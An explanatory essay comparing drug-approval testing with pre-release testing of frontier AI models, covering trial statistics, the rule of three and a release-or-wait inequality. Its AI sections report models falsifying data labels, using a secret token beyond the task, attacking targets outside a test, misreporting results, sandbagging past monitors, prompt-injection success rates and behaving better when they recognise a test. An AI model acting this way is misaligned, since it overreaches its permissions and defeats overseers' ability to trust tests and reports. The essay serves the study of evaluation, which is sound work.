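# Release speed and safety evidence: what drug regulation and AI practice show about releasing products before testing is complete

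## How drugs and AI models reach users, and why testing stops short

Drugs and artificial intelligence (AI) models both go on sale before anyone has finished testing them. A drug company tests a new medicine on a few thousand patients and may then sell it to millions. An AI developer tests a new model, invites a few outside groups to do the same, and opens it to the public. Someone must therefore make a release decision: release the product now, hold it for more testing, or release it only to some users. The United States has made that decision for drugs under much the same legal standard since 1962, while the practice for AI models is a few years old and still changes from one release to the next.

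Both releasing a product and delaying it can hurt people. A harmful drug injures the patients who take it, while a long review of a useful drug leaves other patients untreated. An AI model that is good at finding software flaws can help both defenders and attackers of computer systems. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI paused its model GPT-6 Astra after it triggered safety protocols, then released it about a month later. *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported the release alongside the company's own warning about the model's hacking skill. Its headline cited the "years of research and big bets" behind the model as the reason for going ahead.

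### The drug path

In the United States, a company needs approval from the federal Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it can sell a new drug. Most candidate molecules never get close to approval. The company screens compounds in the laboratory, tests the promising ones on animals, and then asks the FDA for permission to test on people. That request averaged about 14,000 pages, according to *Natural History of a Drug* (2007), a chapter in a drug safety study by the Institute of Medicine, a US advisory body. If the FDA does not object within 30 days, human trials can start.

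Trials come in three phases. The typical figures below are from the FDA's *Step 3*, part of its public guide to drug development.

| Phase | People | Length | What researchers look for | Share of drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 100, often healthy volunteers | Several months | Safe dose, immediate side effects | About 70% |
| 2 | Up to several hundred patients | Several months to 2 years | Side effects, early signs that the drug works | About 33% |
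| 3 | 300 to 3,000 patients | 1 to 4 years | Whether the drug works, and most of the safety data | 25–30% |

Multiply the last column and only 6 or 7 percent of drugs that enter Phase 1 come out the other end. The Institute of Medicine put the share at about 20 percent, but added that others had given lower estimates and that nobody knew the true number. The sizes vary a lot too. Some Phase 3 trials have fewer than 100 patients and some have many thousands, and the FDA approved AZT, an early HIV drug, on Phase 2 results. (A separate route, accelerated approval, lets a company sell on early evidence and prove the benefit afterwards.)

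The company then files a New Drug Application containing every study it has run. According to the FDA's *Step 4*, reviewers have 6 to 10 months to decide on a complete application. Physicians and statisticians review the clinical data, pharmacologists review the animal data, and inspectors visit trial sites to look for fabricated or withheld results. The agency sometimes consults an outside advisory committee as well, and a senior official makes the final decision. Reviewers weigh a drug's safety against its purpose, so they will accept more toxicity in a drug for a deadly cancer than in another antihistamine.

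The FDA long expected two large controlled trials. In February 2026 two of its top officials announced that one would now be the default, if other evidence backed it up. Prasad and Makary (2026), in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*, concede the statistical case for two. If a company tests a useless substance, a single trial will favour it by luck about 250 times in 10,000, and two trials in a row will do so about 6 times (0.025 × 0.025 = 0.000625). They reply that drug developers no longer test substances blindly, that a known mechanism and measurable changes in the body also count as evidence, and that a second trial takes years and costs 30 to 150 million dollars by the estimates they cite. Al-Faruque (2026), in *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs*, reported that former FDA officials objected to how the agency had developed and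 announced the policy. A second trial also exposes more patients to the drug before approval, which gives another chance to detect harms, a benefit the statistical calculation leaves out. Prasad and Makary say little about this beyond pointing to a parallel effort to collect data after approval.

A drug company still has duties after approval. The FDA can require further studies (Phase 4), inspects factories, and collects reports of suspected side effects from doctors, patients and manufacturers. A company generally also needs the agency's approval to change the formulation, the dosage strength or the label. The FDA's *Step 5* explains that oversight continues because it is "impossible" to have complete safety information at the time of approval.

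### Thalidomide and the 1962 amendments

Under a 1938 law, a manufacturer could sell a new drug if the FDA did not act within 60 days. That was still the rule when a company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative that doctors abroad were giving to pregnant women for morning sickness. Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, refused to approve it because the evidence of safety was thin and more anecdotal than clinical.

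By 1962, thalidomide was known to cause birth defects. Thousands of children in Europe, Canada and elsewhere had been born with shortened or missing limbs, and the Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)* puts the worldwide total above ten thousand. Kelsey's refusal had kept the drug out of American pharmacies, but the company had already sent it to 1,200 physicians without the FDA's knowledge, according to the FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development*. About 20,000 people in the United States took it in what amounted to an unregulated trial, and 17 infants were born with deformities. The company had broken no reporting rule, because before 1962 no one had to tell the FDA about tests on humans, according to *FDA Drug Approval* (1980), a study by Congress's audit office, the GAO.

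Congress passed the Kefauver-Harris Amendments unanimously that October. Before, a company could sell a new drug unless the FDA objected. Now it had to wait for the agency's approval, and the agency had 180 days to rule on an application. Companies had to report serious side effects, and researchers had to get informed consent from trial subjects. Manufacturers also had to prove, with "adequate and well-controlled" studies, that a drug worked. This last rule is the foundation of the modern system, though thalidomide's problem was its safety, not its effectiveness as a sedative. Senator Estes Kefauver had begun his hearings in 1959 because he was concerned about drug prices and extravagant advertising. The thalidomide disaster won his bill the votes it needed and led Congress to add safety provisions.

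### The path of a frontier model

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. Its path to the public is less settled than a drug's. OpenAI's process is a convenient example because the company publishes many dated documents along the way. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes the sequence. During training and research, the company keeps a model in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment. It then deploys the model internally, for use within the company, while testing its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) and monitoring it closely. When the company deploys the model externally, it adds protections against misuse by customers and misbehaviour by the model. Procedures for handling and disclosing incidents follow.

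Before general release, the developer runs its own evaluations and lets outsiders run theirs. SecureBio, which assesses whether AI could help someone misuse biology, gives unusually exact dates for its testing in the *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). It got access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026, sent preliminary findings on 30 October, received updated launch candidates on 6 November and delivered its final report on 13 November. OpenAI released the model on 17 November.

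Testing during those three weeks found a fault in the model's protections against biological misuse. The model is trained to refuse dangerous requests, and separate classifiers also block them. With the classifiers switched off, an early version rarely refused one set of hazardous requests that earlier models had always refused. SecureBio reported this, and OpenAI supplied a new version that refused all of them. Versions with the full production safeguards had refused them throughout. A short testing window can therefore be useful, but this case doesn't show how many other faults a longer one would have found.

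Outside test results are sometimes published only after a model's public release. The AI Security Institute, a British government body, published its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) on 1 December, two weeks after GPT-6.2 Astra's general release. The institute had tested both models with their cyber safeguards disabled, and both broke into a realistic simulated company network. This measured the models' capabilities, not what an ordinary customer could get them to do.

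A developer can also stop short of general release and open a model only to selected users. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), which covers a life-sciences model, has a section on "trust-based access". General release puts a model into ordinary products. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, for example, announced availability in ChatGPT, in the company's coding tool and to outside software developers. Developers begin updating a model almost immediately after general release.

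Most public evidence about how AI models are tested comes from system cards, the reports developers publish on a model's tests, risks and safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers training, internal deployment, attempts to trick the model into breaking its rules, false statements, health advice, deception of users, and evaluations by the AI Security Institute and by Apollo Research, an independent testing group. Readers of a system card see only what the developer chose to publish, whereas a drug company filing a New Drug Application must submit all its studies to an agency that can inspect the trial sites. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reports that the industry uses such documents unevenly and that most organisations don't systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems.

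System cards usually draw on a company safety framework, a policy that ties levels of capability to required safeguards. OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) assesses the model against "High" and "Critical" levels in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. In July 2025 OpenAI decided to treat its ChatGPT agent as High capability in biology and chemistry, which triggered the matching safeguards, according to its *ChatGPT agent System Card*. OpenAI wrote the rule, judged that it applied and chose the safeguards. Frameworks can also be vague about when developers must test. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer zero on evaluation frequency because its policy set no interval in time or computing power and included only a promise to "typically repeat evaluations as a frontier AI nears or completes training".

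The biggest practical difference from drugs may be that AI products keep changing. The molecule in a Phase 3 trial is the one that goes on sale, whereas SecureBio's testers got a changed set of configurations eleven days before launch. OpenAI published at least five system cards or addenda in the 75 days between 3 September and 17 November 2026. Besides those already mentioned, they included *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), for an October update, and *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for a model named GPT-6.1 Terra. The FDA takes at least twice those 75 days to review a single application. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) lists the difficulty of defining the product among the reasons why drug-style approval fits frontier AI badly.

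### Two kinds of error

People who decide whether to release a product can make two kinds of error, usually named with terms from statistics. If the starting assumption is that the product is not good enough, a type I error is rejecting that assumption when it is true, and so releasing a product that should have been held. A type II error is keeping the assumption when it is false, and so holding a product that should have been released. Delaying such a product counts as a type II error even if it is eventually approved.

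*Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas* (Carpenter and Ting, 2007) gives an example of each type of error. Its type I example is the painkiller Vioxx. Merck, the drug's maker, withdrew it worldwide in 2004 after a trial found that it doubled the rate of heart attacks and strokes. The type II example is beta-blockers, heart drugs that reached the United States late. William Wardell, a critic of the FDA, estimated that the delay of one beta-blocker caused over 10,000 American deaths a year. Carpenter and Ting add that Wardell had no rigorous statistical method and that they know of no study that has confirmed or refuted his claim. Researchers could count the heart attacks among people taking Vioxx in Merck's trial, but anyone counting deaths from a missing drug has to estimate how many patients would have survived with it.

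Regulators get more blame for approving a harmful drug (a type I error) than for delaying a good one, largely because the victims are easier to identify. In 1976 the FDA approved a swine flu vaccine that caused temporary paralysis in a small number of people. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay*, a critique of the agency, quotes an account of what follows such a mistake: press attention, public anger, congressional hearings and perhaps a ruined career. Patients who die waiting for a drug seldom know that it exists. Alexander Schmidt, a former FDA commissioner, said he could not find one case in which a congressional committee had investigated a failure to approve a drug, while hearings criticising approvals were too many to count (cited in Pandolfi's *The Invisible Graveyard*). Another commissioner, Frank Young, called the agency "a slow-moving target that bleeds profusely when hit" (cited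 in the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The Danger of Too Much Caution*).

These sources want a faster FDA, so their claims call for some scepticism. But GAO, which was not campaigning for faster approvals, heard much the same from FDA officials, who said that hearings in the late 1960s and early 1970s had made the agency "very cautious and conservative". The officials also said that by 1980 Congress was leaning towards more approvals. The Epilepsy Foundation of America had got the FDA to press a manufacturer to apply for approval of sodium valproate, an epilepsy drug. Patients waiting for a drug can make type II errors visible too if they are organised.

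In Carpenter and Ting's formal model, when a product of quality *x* goes on sale, the company gains *x* and the regulator gains *x* − *k*, where *k* stands for the regulator's extra caution. The company would therefore like to sell any product with an expected quality between zero and *k*, but the regulator would refuse it. When an AI developer makes its own release decision, *k* is whatever caution the developer imposes on itself. Unlike an FDA reviewer, the developer also loses sales by waiting.

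### Why testing stops short

Some harms are too rare to turn up in a trial. Bromfenac, a painkiller, was on the American market for 11 months in 1997 and 1998 before its maker withdrew it. The Institute of Medicine reports that it caused serious and sometimes fatal liver damage in about one user in 20,000, so a trial of 3,000 patients would most likely have included no cases. Tests of AI models can also miss rare failures, with the added danger that people who want a model to misbehave will look for those failures deliberately. SecureBio notes that users might get around classifiers with a cleverly built request, so it matters that the underlying model refuses as well.

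Other harms take time to appear. According to slides from the FDA, patients may take a drug for a chronic illness for years, although its trial lasted only several weeks or months. SecureBio's whole assessment took 18 days, which is too short to find damage that a model does only over months of daily use.

Drug trials often exclude people who have a second illness or take other medicines, generally exclude pregnant women, and include too few elderly and very sick people. Those people still take the drug once it is on sale. Henkel, writing for the FDA in 1998, noted that no trial can cover every combination with other medicines. Doctors also prescribe drugs for conditions the drugs were never tested on, and by one count that the Institute of Medicine cites, such uses made up 21 percent of 725 million prescriptions in 2001. The gap between testing and use is probably wider for AI. A frontier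 model's capabilities depend on how people phrase requests and what tools and other software they connect to it, as Ziosi and colleagues observe, and testers see only a few of those arrangements.

The last limit on testing is cost, along with the pressure to release a product. The FDA could in principle require trials with tens of thousands of patients for every drug, but the Institute of Medicine considered this unrealistic as a routine requirement because it would greatly increase costs and delay patients' access to useful drugs. AI developers face similar pressures, since they have already spent a great deal on each model and rivals are about to release competing ones. More testing would find more faults in either field, but it would also delay release by weeks or years, and the people who lose out from the delay are often not the people the testing protects.

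## What a limited amount of testing can show

Statisticians use the rule of three to work out how many patients a trial needs to catch a harm as rare as bromfenac's liver damage. The formula also applies to testing AI models with prompts, though more of its assumptions fail there.

### The rule of three

Suppose a drug harms each patient with probability *p*, independently of the others. One patient escapes with probability 1 − *p*, and all *n* patients in a trial escape with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The larger *p* is, the more surprising a trial without a single case becomes. Researchers usually draw the line at a 5 percent chance:

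(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Take natural logarithms of both sides and this becomes *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is very close to −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*. So *np* ≈ 3, and

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If none of *n* patients suffers a particular harm, the 95 percent upper bound on its rate is about 3/*n*. A trial of 3,000 patients with no liver failure is consistent with a rate as high as 1 in 1,000. By the same formula, a company needs about 60,000 patients to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one case of a harm that affects one user in 20,000, as bromfenac's did.

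If the true rate were higher than 3/*n*, a trial with no cases would happen less than 5 percent of the time. The bound is an upper limit, not an estimate, and the true rate may well be zero. For 99 percent confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6, and a single observed case raises the 95 percent bound to about 4.7/*n*. Lowering the bound tenfold takes ten times as many patients.

### RotaShield

In August 1998 the FDA licensed RotaShield, the first vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea in infants. In earlier trials, 5 of the 10,054 infants who received the vaccine and 1 of the 4,633 in the comparison groups developed intussusception, a bowel obstruction in which one stretch of intestine slides inside the next.

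The harm therefore appeared before approval, but investigators could not attribute it to the vaccine, because some infants develop intussusception without being vaccinated. If the vaccine had been harmless, each of the six cases would have had a 68 percent chance of falling in the larger, vaccinated group. At least five of the six would have fallen in that group by chance about 39 percent of the time. The label listed the condition as a possible side effect, and the vaccine went on sale.

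Within a year, American infants had received roughly 1.5 million doses. In July 1999, after 15 reports of intussusception, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommended suspending the vaccine, and the manufacturer withdrew it that October. Murphy and colleagues (2001), in *Intussusception among Infants Given an Oral Rotavirus Vaccine*, later estimated one extra case for every 4,670 to 9,474 infants vaccinated. At those rates, the trials should have contained one or two extra cases, with a 12 to 35 percent chance of none. One or two extra cases would not have shown that the vaccine raised the risk, because intussusception also occurs in unvaccinated infants. The rule of three gives the number of patients needed to see a single case, which is enough only when the harm hardly ever occurs without the drug. Otherwise, investigators have to show an excess, which takes more patients.

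Regulators wanted much larger trials for the next rotavirus vaccines. Merck tested RotaTeq on about 68,000 infants, half of whom got the vaccine, and GlaxoSmithKline tested Rotarix on about 63,000. If RotaTeq had been as risky as RotaShield, its trial should have produced about four to seven extra cases. Investigators counted six cases among vaccinated infants and five among the others in the six weeks after a dose. After years of use, however, the CDC estimated the risk from the newer vaccines at between one in 20,000 and one in 100,000 infants, which is too low for a trial of 68,000 to detect reliably.

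### How many patients, and for how long

Few drugs get a trial near that size. *Number of Patients Studied Prior to Approval of New Medicines* (Duijnhoven et al., 2013) examined 200 medicines that the European Medicines Agency approved between 2000 and 2010. The median number of patients studied before approval was 1,708 for standard medicines and 438 for orphan medicines, which treat rare diseases. At those medians, by the rule of three, a harm that appeared in no patient could still affect 1 in 570 users of a standard medicine and 1 in 146 users of an orphan medicine.

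Companies had studied long-term use in even fewer patients. For 46 percent of the 84 medicines for chronic conditions, they had followed fewer than 1,000 patients for six months, and for 58 percent, fewer than 1,000 for a year. Most companies still met the international guideline on trial size, which sets a minimum of 300 patients treated for six months and 100 treated for a year. The guideline bases the figure of 100 on the rule of three, by which the one-year rate of serious reactions is probably no higher than 3 percent if none of the 100 patients has one.

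Adding patients to a trial doesn't reveal harms that begin after the trial ends. Treating 1,000 people for a year and treating 12,000 for a month both provide 12,000 patient-months, and the two trials are equally informative if the risk is the same every month. Neither can detect a harm that begins in the second year of treatment.

### Ten thousand clean prompts

Testing an AI model costs far less per trial than testing a drug, so developers can afford to run more trials, and they also need to. Suppose a developer sends a model 10,000 test prompts and gets no dangerous answers. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is then 3 in 10,000. If people send the model a billion queries a day, a failure rate at that bound would mean 300,000 failures a day. The true number could also be zero, and the developer couldn't tell which from this test. Lowering the bound to one failure a day would take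 three billion test prompts with no dangerous answers, equal to three days of ordinary use.

As a model's failures become rarer, testers need more runs to find them. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra describes a test in which Apollo Research gave the model a simulated research task and checked whether it falsified data labels. Astra did so in 17 of 10,000 runs, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100. A hundred runs were easily enough to reveal the problem in Sol, but the same number would have had an 84 percent chance of showing no falsification by Astra.

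The company also replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its employees' past work, with Astra writing the last step of each. A monitor flagged 34 of the results (0.063 percent) for serious misbehaviour, meaning something a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. In one case, the user asked about duplicate notifications, and Astra extracted a secret token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. GPT-5.6 Sol received 73 flags on the same tasks. Neither model received a flag at the top severity level, which covers actions that form part of a broader misaligned plan. With none in 54,218 tasks, the upper bound on the rate of top-level flags is about 1 in 18,000.

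That bound depends on the monitor, an AI model that reads the other model's reasoning. If the monitor catches only a share *s* of the failures, the bound rises from 3/*n* to 3/(*sn*), so missing half of them doubles it. Replaying only the last step also cannot reveal problems that build up over a whole session of the model's own decisions, much as a drug trial with short follow-up misses harms that take time to develop.

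### Forecasting failures that tests have not produced

A simple count of failures throws information away. A model that would give a dangerous answer once in a thousand tries and a model that never would would almost always look identical after one try each. To capture this difference, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measure each test query's elicitation probability, which is the chance that the model's answer shows the bad behaviour if the same query is sent again. They can estimate it by sending the query many times or, for a particular harmful sentence, calculate it directly from the probabilities the model assigns to each word.

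Most of the danger comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities. As the number of queries grows, the highest probability rises fairly regularly, with its negative logarithm falling as a power of the number of queries. Jones and colleagues fit this relationship to the ten highest values in the test set and extend it to larger numbers of queries.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the worst query in 100 succeeds once in a million tries (10⁻⁶), and the worst in 1,000 succeeds once in 10,000 tries (10⁻⁴). The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it keeps shrinking by a third with each tenfold increase in queries, the worst query in 10,000 will succeed about once in 460 tries, the worst in 100,000 once in 60, and the worst in a million once in 15. Results from a thousand queries that all looked harmless would then be evidence that someone, among a million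 attempts, will find a wording that works quite often.

The researchers tried this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using Claude models from 2024. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000. The misuse forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true value 86 percent of the time. Across all the settings for worst-query risk, the share was 72 percent and the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50, so some of the misses must have been very large. A simpler method, which fitted a standard curve to all the queries instead of the top ten, had an average error of 2.4 powers of ten. Its forecasts were too low 72 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the new method. Forecasting too low is worse than forecasting too high because it gives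 the developer false confidence.

Most of those experiments tracked the probability of one exact harmful sentence. In a smaller and more realistic check, Jones and colleagues sampled full answers and looked for a telltale keyword. Their forecasts of when the worst query would succeed more than half the time were right in 75 percent of cases. They also forecast the worst-case probability that a model would pick power-seeking or self-preserving options in multiple-choice questions, with an average error of 5 percentage points.

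A factor of ten is poor accuracy for a forecast by most standards, but the rule of three gives only an upper limit. Nobody has shown that the line stays straight far enough. The experiments covered at most three powers of ten, and going from 1,000 test queries to a billion real ones means covering six. The method also assumes that the test queries and the real ones come from the same source.

### Real prompts are not random draws

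The rule of three relies on the same assumption, that each test is an independent draw from the situations in which the product will be used. Drug trials violate this assumption when they exclude pregnant women or the very old, but their participants are at least real patients with the disease, whereas people have to invent or select most AI test prompts.

Suppose a tester runs each of 100 scenarios 100 times and sees no failures. If failure depends mainly on the scenario, the 10,000 runs amount to a sample of only about 100, and the upper bound on the failure rate is nearer to 3 percent than to 3 in 10,000. Apollo ran a version of its data-labelling task in which the prompt explained the harm that false labels would do, and Astra falsified nothing in 20,000 runs. This bounds the failure rate at 1 in 6,700 only for that task with that explanation, because the runs did not cover 20,000 different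 situations.

Small changes in the wording of a test's instructions can greatly change the result. In another test that OpenAI reports, the AI Security Institute gave Astra hard hacking exercises in a simulated environment where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs (12 percent). When the instructions ruled out the internet more explicitly, it attacked outside targets in 2 of 500 (0.4 percent). The model's "true" rate depends on how customers write their instructions, which nobody knows before release, so neither figure can be taken as that rate.

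Even a perfect sample of today's use would go out of date. In *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026) point out that people change their behaviour in response to a system's answers and find uses its makers never intended, and they give the example of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot from 2016. Testers also have to agree on what counts as a failure. A surgeon can say whether an infant has a bowel obstruction, but "unsafe" has no settled definition, so two auditors can disagree about the same data. Vadlamani and colleagues cite the dispute over COMPAS, a tool American courts used to predict reoffending. Journalists found it unfair to Black defendants by one definition of fairness, and its developer defended it by another.

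Attackers choose their prompts deliberately, trying one wording after another and keeping the one that works. The average failure rate therefore matters less here than the chance that at least one of many attempts succeeds. If each attempt works independently with probability *p*, that chance after *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ, so a rate of 1 in 1,000 gives an attacker a 63 percent chance after 1,000 attempts. Real attackers do better because they learn from each failure.

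Some of Astra's tests measure repeated attacks directly. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, used 1,810 attacks that hide malicious instructions in outside content, such as a web page the model reads. It estimated an 8.5 percent chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed in a given scenario, down from 27 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra resisted 99.79 percent of OpenAI's own automated attacks of the same kind, on average. The figures aren't directly comparable because the attacks differ, but the 99.79 percent figure alone would mislead a reader about what a persistent attacker could do.

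### When testers fail to bring out an ability

In tests of what a model can do, one success proves that the model has an ability, but a failure may mean either that it lacks the ability or that the tester used a poor prompt, gave it the wrong tools or stopped too early. Researchers use "elicitation" to mean getting a model to show its full ability, and "under-elicitation" to mean falling short of that.

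A small number of test runs can miss an ability by chance. On a set of especially difficult hacking problems, Astra at its highest reasoning setting found the legitimate solution 1.3 percent of the time. At that rate, a tester who made ten runs from the set would have an 88 percent chance of seeing no successes.

What testing can show also depends on the tester's access to the model. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels. With black-box access, testers can send prompts and read the answers, sometimes along with the model's written reasoning. Grey-box access adds some internal data, such as the probability of each word. White-box access gives testers everything, including the ability to retrain the model. Outside testers often get only black-box access, so they can't use the low-compute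 version of the forecasting method above, which needs word probabilities.

If testers can use only the public product, its safeguards may block requests that the underlying model could have answered, and query limits may leave them with too few runs for a reliable result. Charnock and colleagues therefore recommend giving testers versions without refusals, and say that reading the model's reasoning helps testers tell a refusal from a real inability. They concede that with wider access, a tester could leak a way around the safeguards, and the developer has to spend staff time on supervision. They think ordinary precautions from other industries, such as temporary accounts and non-disclosure agreements, would deal with most of these problems.

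A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI found that Astra, when instructed to sandbag, could do so without setting off monitors built to catch sandbagging. OpenAI does not report that Astra sandbagged without being told to, but the finding weakens the argument that monitors would have noticed if it had. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that the company's models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes.

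### When models recognise the test

Volkswagen once programmed diesel cars to detect laboratory emissions tests and run cleanly only during them. Language models learn to recognize tests through training, without anyone programming them to do so. If they act on this ability, good test results may not carry over to ordinary use. Researchers call the ability evaluation awareness, and in 2026 they measured it in several ways.

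Three results about models' awareness of being tested look similar but measure different things. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models 746 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked questions such as whether the exchange seemed to serve a real task or an assessment. Apollo and OpenAI searched Astra's written reasoning for remarks about being tested. Anthropic examined the internal workings of Claude Mythos 5.2 for signs that awareness of a test had affected its behavior. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's result.

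| Measured by | Model | What the number means | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 12 models, asked directly | Chance of rating a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one (50% is guessing) | 76% to 89% |
| Apollo Research | GPT-6 Astra | Share of test runs where the written reasoning mentions a test | 41.1%, or 50.6% at the highest reasoning setting |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | The same, in replayed coding work | 9.6% |
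| Anthropic, as reported by cheema | Claude Mythos 5.2 | Share of audit transcripts where awareness of a test seems to have affected a choice | 43% |

The trend is upward. Li and colleagues found that the newest model in each company's line was the best at telling tests from real use. Apollo's figure for the older GPT-5.5 was 27.7 percent, compared with 41.1 percent for Astra at the same setting. Anthropic's figures for three earlier models were between 32 and 36 percent.

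All of these measurements are imperfect. Asking a model whether it is in a test may itself prompt it to suspect one. Li and colleagues used a ranking score because a uniform push towards "test" leaves the ranking unchanged, but they admit that the push may not be uniform. They also found that real-use transcripts seemed more or less test-like depending on which model had written them, which accounted for about 11 percent of the variation in scores. Searching the written reasoning can instead undercount recognition, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

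Developers most need to know how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour, but there is much less evidence on this. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tried to measure the effect with a small experiment. Given a planted opportunity to cheat, Claude Fable 5.2 did so in 34 percent of runs. Adding one line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour reduced the rate to 7 percent. The same line made almost no difference for the earlier Fable 5.1 (57 percent against 53). The experiment took a couple of days and covered only one environment, and peralice calls it very tentative. Being told about a test is also different from working it out. But the drop is large, and cheema complains that Anthropic's system card gives little or no estimate of the size or direction of such an effect.

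A model that behaves well when it suspects a test will look safer than it is, but suspecting a test can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. This second error was the concern in the AI Security Institute's hacking exercises, where Astra often considered that its surroundings might be simulated. If it attacked outside targets only when it had correctly worked out that they were fake, the 60 runs are weaker evidence of what it would do to real ones. The institute was still investigating this when OpenAI published the results.

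In a partial check on its replayed coding tasks, OpenAI removed every case in which either model's reasoning mentioned a test. Astra still had about 57 percent fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol. This gives some reassurance about the comparison between the two models, but the check would miss cases where a model recognized a test without mentioning it.

In a simple case, a model recognises half of its tests and always behaves well when it does. Of 20,000 clean runs, only the 10,000 it did not recognise as tests count as evidence, so the rule of three's upper bound on the failure rate doubles from 1 in 6,700 to 1 in 3,300. If the model recognises every test, clean runs give no upper bound, however many there are.

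### What more testing time buys

More testing time helps with rare failures under known conditions. Doubling the number of runs halves the upper bound on the failure rate, and twice as many infants would have given the RotaShield investigators a better chance of seeing an excess of intussusception. Longer drug trials also find harms that take longer to appear, as long as they appear before the trial ends.

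With AI models, the larger gain from more testing time may come from better tests. Charnock and colleagues argue that longer windows let evaluators design tests for the particular model, adapt them, and find mistakes in their own set-up. Developers make such mistakes too. OpenAI corrected Astra's health scores 19 days after release because it had misconfigured the evaluation. More time also lets people read what the model did. When peralice first skimmed the runs that an automatic grader had marked as cheating, the grader seemed to be wrong. A closer look showed that Fable 5.2 had misreported the numbers in its own code.

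Repeating a test that the model recognises doesn't help much. Apollo had three days with Astra and concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way, both because the testing period was short and because Astra often recognised the tests. More time would fix the first problem, but it would help with the second only if testers used it to build more convincing tests, for example from records of real work, as OpenAI did with its coding tasks. Even in those tasks, Astra's reasoning mentioned a test in 9.6 percent of cases, compared with 0.76 percent in the original traffic.

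Testing before release, however long it lasts, cannot show what customers will do with a product they haven't seen yet, or what attackers will come up with once they can share their discoveries. That evidence has to come from use, so a small first release and a working system for detecting harm can be more useful than another month of the same tests.

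## Weighing the cost of waiting against the harm of early release

More testing is worthwhile if it prevents more harm than the delay causes. A short inequality can express this comparison. Its inputs are hard to measure, but working through it shows which of them can change the decision. Economists have published fuller models of the same choice, which differ mainly in their assumptions about how people find out that a product is harmful.

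### A release-or-wait inequality

A developer has a product ready for sale and can release it now or test it for another *T* weeks. People would gain *b* units of benefit a week from using it. Benefits and harms share a unit, such as dollars or years of healthy life. The product has a serious unnoticed defect with probability *p*, and the extra testing would find such a defect with probability *s*. Once on sale, a defective product causes *h* units of harm a week for the *D* weeks before anyone detects the problem, plus an irreversible harm *K*.

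If the developer releases now, the expected harm is *p*(*hD* + *K*). If it waits, a defect reaches the public only when testing misses it, so the expected harm falls to *p*(1 − *s*)(*hD* + *K*), but users lose *bT* of benefit. Waiting pays when

*p* · *s* · (*hD* + *K*) > *bT*

Let *b* = 10, *T* = 4, *p* = 0.05, *s* = 0.5 and *hD* = 200. Waiting loses 40 units. If *K* is 1,000, waiting prevents 0.05 × 0.5 × 1,200 = 30 units of expected harm, so the developer should release. If *K* is 2,000, it prevents 55, so the developer should wait. The decision changes at *K* = 1,400, so two people who agree about everything else can reach opposite decisions if they differ somewhat on how bad the worst outcome would be.

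The chance of finding the defect, *s*, matters as much as the chance that there is one. For an AI model that can detect when it is being tested, *s* may be close to zero for defects in its behaviour. If so, waiting prevents almost no harm from those defects, however large *K* is.

Each extra week of testing also prevents less harm than the one before. If a testing team finds half of all defects in four weeks, and finds the same share of the remaining defects each week, that share is about 16 percent. With *K* = 2,000, the first week prevents 17.5 units of expected harm, the second 14.7, the third 12.4, the fourth 10.4 and the fifth 8.8. Each week of waiting costs 10 units, so the developer should stop after the fourth. With *K* = 1,000, even the first week prevents only 9.5 units, less than the cost of waiting.

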